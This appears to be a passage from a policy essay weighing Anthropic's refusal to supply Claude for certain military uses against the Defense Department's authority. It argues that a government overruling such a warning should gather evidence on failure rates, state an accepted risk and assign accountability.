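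The three companies may have run weapons tests in secret. On the public record, their willingness to sign shows what legal and commercial risks they accept, but not whether GPT, Gemini or Grok can tell a tanker from a launcher.

### A developer's knowledge and a government's accountability

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. This objection would be overwhelming if a company could stop an attack in progress, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they do not see the intelligence or answer for a lost battle. Michael's claim that the Department would have had to phone the company for exceptions is alarming for the same reason, although Anthropic denies having sought such a role.

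Refusing in advance to supply a product for a certain use is different, because the army then knows before the war what it lacks and can buy it elsewhere. The distinction would matter less if every capable developer refused, since together their refusals would amount to a veto. But in 2026, three large competitors had agreed to the Department's terms.

Whether a model is reliable enough depends on two questions. The first is how often it fails, which must be settled by evidence, not by military rank or elected office. The second is how many failures are acceptable. That is a decision about other people's lives, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority to make it. A government can decide that defending a city justifies a 2% risk of hitting the wrong vehicle, but it needs evidence that the risk is 2%.

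Anthropic's warning deserves considerable weight on the factual question. The company knows how Claude was trained, and it gave up a large contract rather than withdraw the warning. People are usually more believable when they testify against their own financial interest, though Anthropic also profits from its reputation for caution, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. But Anthropic is mostly reporting a lack of evidence, so good evidence from the Department should outweigh its warning.

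Military aviation already works roughly this way. A manufacturer states the speeds and loads at which it has tested an aircraft. A military authority can approve higher ones without the manufacturer's permission, but only after its own test flights. A general cannot use his rank to skip that testing.

Government accountability is weaker in practice than in theory. Voters and courts can punish a bad decision only if they hear of it, and the Pentagon has not released its report on the Minab school. The office that would independently check autonomous weapons has lost about half its staff. Accountability also comes after the event. A court-martial may establish who was responsible for attacking the wrong truck, but protecting the people in it would have required finding the fault beforehand.

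The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that law should set the limits, instead of "unilateral decisions made by the Pentagon or by Silicon Valley". Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a bill that would limit lethal autonomous weapons, and her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) gives human accountability as the reason. Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk the country accepts. But it is no better than anyone else at guessing the error rate, so a useful law would also require the Department to measure it and show the result to people outside the chain of command.

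If the Department wants to overrule a developer's warning about the drone above the trucks, it can run the trials, state the failure rate it is willing to accept, and have a named official take responsibility for the result in writing. It should not overrule the warning just because other suppliers gave none, since as far as outsiders know, those suppliers have not tested their models for this use either.
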